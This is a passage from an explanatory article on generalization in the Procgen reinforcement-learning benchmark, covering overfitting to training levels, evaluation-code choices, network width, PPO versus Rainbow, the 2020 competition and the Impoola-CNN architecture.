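A blind Plunder agent scores about 3 points, so an agent that scores below 8 on its training levels could hardly score more than 5 points lower on new levels, even if nothing it had learned carried over.

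PPO scored far higher in Plunder in the same number of timesteps when it trained on a different number of levels, so the game's difficulty alone doesn't explain the low score. Some of the highest scores in the table may come from sets of fewer than 500 levels, which are easier to memorize. But Cobbe and colleagues report that in many games, training scores rise with the size of the set once it passes a threshold. They attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, as they had for CoinRun-Platforms. In Plunder, the better of two algorithms also reached about 20 points when it trained on unlimited levels. Training on too few levels can therefore lower an agent's score even on those levels.

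*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports more exact scores for the easy setting, giving PPO's returns after 25M timesteps. The last two columns show these returns converted with OpenAI's constants.

| Game | Training levels | New levels | Normalized, training | Normalized, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| BossFight | 10.3 | 9.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
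| Leaper | 7.1 | 6.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| BigFish | 18.1 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Plunder | 8.9 | 6.1 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Maze | 9.9 | 5.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Heist | 8.8 | 2.7 | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| Mean of all sixteen games | | | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The Plunder and Maze agents did almost equally badly on new levels. The Maze agent solved nearly all its training mazes but learned almost nothing that worked in others, while the Plunder agent never learned to play well even on its training levels. The gap between training and test performance was therefore large in Maze and small in Plunder, so looking only at the gap would make Plunder's problem seem minor.

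Maze and Heist have remained difficult. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls them the hardest Procgen games for generalization, and says that until recently, methods had made only minor improvements over a random walk. In Keshari's Heist experiments, agents trained for 8M timesteps on easy levels averaged 2.88 points on new levels, while random players averaged 3.15. Training for 25M timesteps raised the agents' score on their training levels to 6.94, about twice that of a random player, but did not improve their score on new levels.

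### How the scores were measured

The training code that Cobbe and colleagues released includes commands for reproducing the 500-level baseline and plotting its curves. Four of the eight parallel processes train on the 500 levels, and the other four use the current network to play unseen levels without learning from them.

Keshari examined this code and eleven other Procgen codebases. In OpenAI's code and five others, the reported test score is a running average over recent episodes, so it combines results from successive versions of the policy. Late in a long training run, those versions are probably similar, but Keshari didn't measure how much difference this makes.

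Eleven of the twelve codebases test agents on unseen levels, and all eleven sample the actions of PPO and similar agents from the policy's probabilities. In nine of them, the test code doesn't set this explicitly. The choice can greatly affect scores. In Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while a random player scored 1.17. But in FruitBot, always taking the most probable action worked better, so researchers can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment.

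### Training on one hard level

Procgen's exploration mode limits levels the most, with a single difficult level for each of eight games, and PPO scored 0 in all eight. Cobbe and colleagues compare these levels to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game notorious for rewards that are hard to find. They conclude that a greater variety of levels can make exploration easier. But they picked these levels for their difficulty, and an agent training on one easy level might well have solved it.

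### Levels in a fixed order

An Atari agent starts every episode at the same point and sees later parts of the game only if it survives the earlier ones. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this by arranging Procgen levels in a fixed sequence:

1. Every episode begins on the first level.
2. When the agent completes a level, it moves on to the next one and keeps its points.
3. When it fails, the episode ends, and the next episode starts from the first level again.

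The researchers used the easy setting because the hard one would have made training much more difficult in this arrangement, and they ran each game four times. To test the agents, they changed only the order of the levels, presenting a random sequence in each episode.

In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels of the fixed sequence, and their training scores rose steadily. Their scores on random sequences stayed extremely low by comparison. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the training scores gave "an illusion of meaningful progress" and that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

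The paper says that agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game, but its CoinRun chart suggests that at least some agents got much further. The chart's scale for training scores goes up to 1,200 points, and each coin is worth 10, so a score of 1,200 requires completing 120 levels in a row.

The charts also make the gap look larger than an ordinary test would. Suppose an agent has the same probability p of clearing each new level. The average number of levels it clears before its first failure is

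p / (1 − p).

An agent that clears 50% of new levels gets through an average of one before failing, an agent that clears 90% gets through nine, and one that clears 99% gets through 99. In CoinRun, those agents would score about 10, 90 and 990 points. On a chart that goes up to 1,200, the first would seem to have learned nothing, although it can clear half of all levels. That is still a weak result in CoinRun, because a blind agent can do the same. The charts clearly show overfitting, but they can't show whether an agent's skill on new levels is zero or mediocre.

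### What the fixed sequence says about Atari

The experiment supports part of OpenAI's criticism of the ALE. It shows that an agent can appear to make excellent progress through a game in which everything is fixed and still be unable to play other levels of the same game. Someone who saw only the training scores, as Atari researchers usually did, would not have known about this failure.

The Procgen results don't show how much Atari agents overfit, because Procgen levels are short, the agents played on the easy setting, and the games were deterministic. Machado and colleagues had recommended sticky actions for Atari the year before, but Cobbe and colleagues didn't test whether sticky actions would narrow the gap between training and test performance. The maze experiments suggest that sticky actions would not have closed the gap, since agents memorized mazes despite random delays.

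The fixed sequence also affected how many levels an agent trained on and how much it practiced each one. An agent that rarely passes the 20th level trains on only about 20 levels, and it practices the first ones far more than the last. Agents trained on 100 levels in random order already overfit strongly, so the small number of levels could explain most of the result. To isolate the effect of the order, the researchers could have trained a second group of agents on the same 20 levels in random order.

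Later tests on altered Atari games, such as *Breakout* with a red paddle and ball, give more direct evidence that Atari agents depend on details of the games they trained on. The fixed-sequence experiment is better evidence that Atari-style scores can't rule out memorization.

### Wider networks

Cobbe and colleagues next compared four networks on unlimited levels and on the 500-level test. Three were versions of IMPALA-CNN with one, two and four times the usual number of channels. The fourth was the older Nature-CNN.

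Multiplying the channels by k multiplies the number of weights by roughly k², because every output channel has a filter for every input channel. A layer with 32 input and 32 output channels has 9,248 weights, and one with 64 of each has 36,928, almost exactly four times as many.

The total number of weights in IMPALA-CNN grows more slowly than k², because the large fully connected layer after the image layers grows only in proportion to k. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) count 626,256 weights in the standard network and 1,441,680 in the double-width one, about 2.3 times as many. At four times the width, the network would have about 5.8 times as many weights as the standard one, rather than 16 times as many.

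Cobbe and colleagues also divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by √k. The starting weights of a wider network are smaller by about the same factor, so this keeps the steps in proportion to the weights. The learning rate was 0.0005 for the standard network, about 0.00035 at double width and 0.00025 at four times the width. Trumpp and colleagues later tried several learning rates for the double-width network and found that 0.00035 worked best with PPO.

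The wider networks learned faster on unlimited levels and scored higher on new levels after training on 500. The improvement was fairly consistent across the suite, though larger in some games. Nature-CNN, which had only lagged behind IMPALA-CNN in the 2018 version of CoinRun, almost completely failed to train on Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues observe that small networks often struggle with the variety of Procgen's levels.

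Every network in the comparison trained for the same number of timesteps. A network with four times as many channels needs about 16 times as much computation in most of its convolutional layers, so the results don't show which network is best for a given amount of computation.

Stacking four images or adding an LSTM made little difference overall. The LSTM helped in Jumper, where the agent has to find its way around a large level, but training with it was unstable in Leaper and Ninja.

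### PPO and Rainbow

Rainbow can be more sample-efficient than PPO because it reuses past experience. Cobbe and colleagues compared the two on unlimited levels, using IMPALA-CNN for both.

With its default settings, Rainbow learned almost nothing useful. The researchers suspected that the variety of levels made its updates too erratic, because each update reflects only a small sample of past play. They ran eight copies of the learner in parallel and averaged the updates, which helped greatly. To save time, they also made each batch 16 times larger and updated the network one sixteenth as often.

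Even then, PPO was much more consistent across the suite, although Rainbow did significantly better in several games. Cobbe and colleagues could not explain why Rainbow was unstable in the others.

One possible reason is the discount factor, which was 0.999 for PPO and 0.99 for Rainbow. In games with a single distant reward, the lower value gives Rainbow a much weaker incentive to pursue it. The researchers didn't test Rainbow with PPO's discount factor, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of this setting.

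They also didn't compare PPO and Rainbow on a limited set of levels. Wang and colleagues later trained Rainbow on 500 levels and found that mixreg significantly improved its scores on new levels. In the easy generalization test, Trumpp and colleagues found that an improved deep Q-network, a relative of Rainbow, did much worse overall than PPO.

### The 2020 competition

The first large-scale attempt to beat the baselines was the 2020 NeurIPS competition, which attracted 545 participants from 44 countries. Agents trained for 8M timesteps. According to AIcrowd, the platform that ran the competition, this was enough for PPO to make real progress but generally too little for it to finish learning.

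Mohanty and colleagues report the final scores of the top ten teams, averaged over the sixteen public games and four hidden ones. Each score is the best of three attempts. The table shows some of these scores.

| Entry | Algorithm | Trained on 200 levels | Trained on unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.494 | 0.639 |
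| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

The winning team used Phasic Policy Gradient, a modification of PPO that Cobbe, Hilton, Klimov and Schulman published that year. All four had worked on CoinRun or Procgen. The method partly separates training the policy from training the value estimates, which lets it reuse more of the agent's past play.

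Much of the improvement didn't require a new algorithm. MSRL kept PPO but used a larger network, an L2 penalty and carefully tuned settings. In the generalization track, this closed about 80% of the gap between the baseline and the winner. The baseline was evidently far from the best PPO could do in 8M timesteps.

The two tracks also produced different rankings. Joao Schapke came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200. An algorithm that learns quickly from unlimited levels doesn't necessarily generalize best from a small set.

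Another team, Gamma, ran into the problem that Keshari later measured. Its agents got stuck when they always chose the most probable action, but sometimes died when they drew actions at random. As a compromise, the team kept drawing actions at random but made the most probable ones even more likely, which raised scores in every game.

### Scores since the competition

Researchers have since raised scores on the hard setting, but new levels remain difficult. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives results for all sixteen games after 200M timesteps. Normalized with OpenAI's constants, the mean return on the test levels is about 0.31 for PPO, 0.37 for mixreg, and 0.40 for CLOP, the paper's own method. CLOP randomly swaps nearby positions in the network's internal representation of the screen, so the agent can't depend too much on an object's exact position.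 It raised the BigFish score from 1.7 to 13.1, but in Maze it scored 2.8, below the 4 points a blind agent can get.

More recent results are hard to compare with the 2019 baseline, and there is no single current record, because researchers have changed the protocol. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500 hard levels but covers only eight games and stops after 50M timesteps. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) also uses 500 hard levels but reports results for only four games. Trumpp and colleagues cover the full suite but train on 1,000 hard levels for 100M timesteps. They attribute the 100M timesteps to the original recommendations, which call for 500 levels and 200M timesteps.

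### A smaller network that generalizes better

Trumpp and colleagues found a weakness in IMPALA-CNN by accident. While they were experimenting with removing weights from the network, a programming mistake removed nearly all the weights from its large fully connected layer and none from the rest of the network, but the agent still played well.

In the double-width network, the last image layer produces 64 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. IMPALA-CNN connects each of these 4,096 numbers to 256 units, which takes over a million weights, or 73% of the total. The new network, Impoola-CNN, first replaces each grid with its average, so only 64 numbers go into the fully connected layer. That layer then needs only 16,640 weights, and the whole network shrinks from 1,441,680 weights to 409,488.

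On the easy setting, the largest Impoola-CNN scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN in the study, with 35% fewer weights. These scores are averages of the middle half of the results. At double width, the two networks scored similarly on the easy training levels, so most of the benefit there was in generalization. On hard levels, Impoola-CNN did better in training too.

Averaging discards much of the information about where something is on the screen. Trumpp and colleagues tested the effect in BigFish by shifting all the fish together by up to eight pixels. The IMPALA-CNN agent's action probabilities changed considerably, while the Impoola-CNN agent's stayed fairly stable. An agent that reacts to a fish the same way wherever it appears has less to learn from each new level, much like the convolutional agents in the maze study.

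Impoola-CNN's gains were largest in games where the character moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the character, IMPALA-CNN led early in training on easy levels. On hard levels, Impoola-CNN eventually overtook it in these games too.

The competitor ttom had already averaged the output of the last image layer on Procgen in 2020, and reported higher scores with far fewer weights. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that, in RL from images more generally, averaging can match or beat more complicated methods for making large networks work. Cobbe and colleagues' 2019 finding that wider networks generalize better was correct for the networks they tested, but most of the weights in the standard IMPALA-CNN were in a layer that needed very few.
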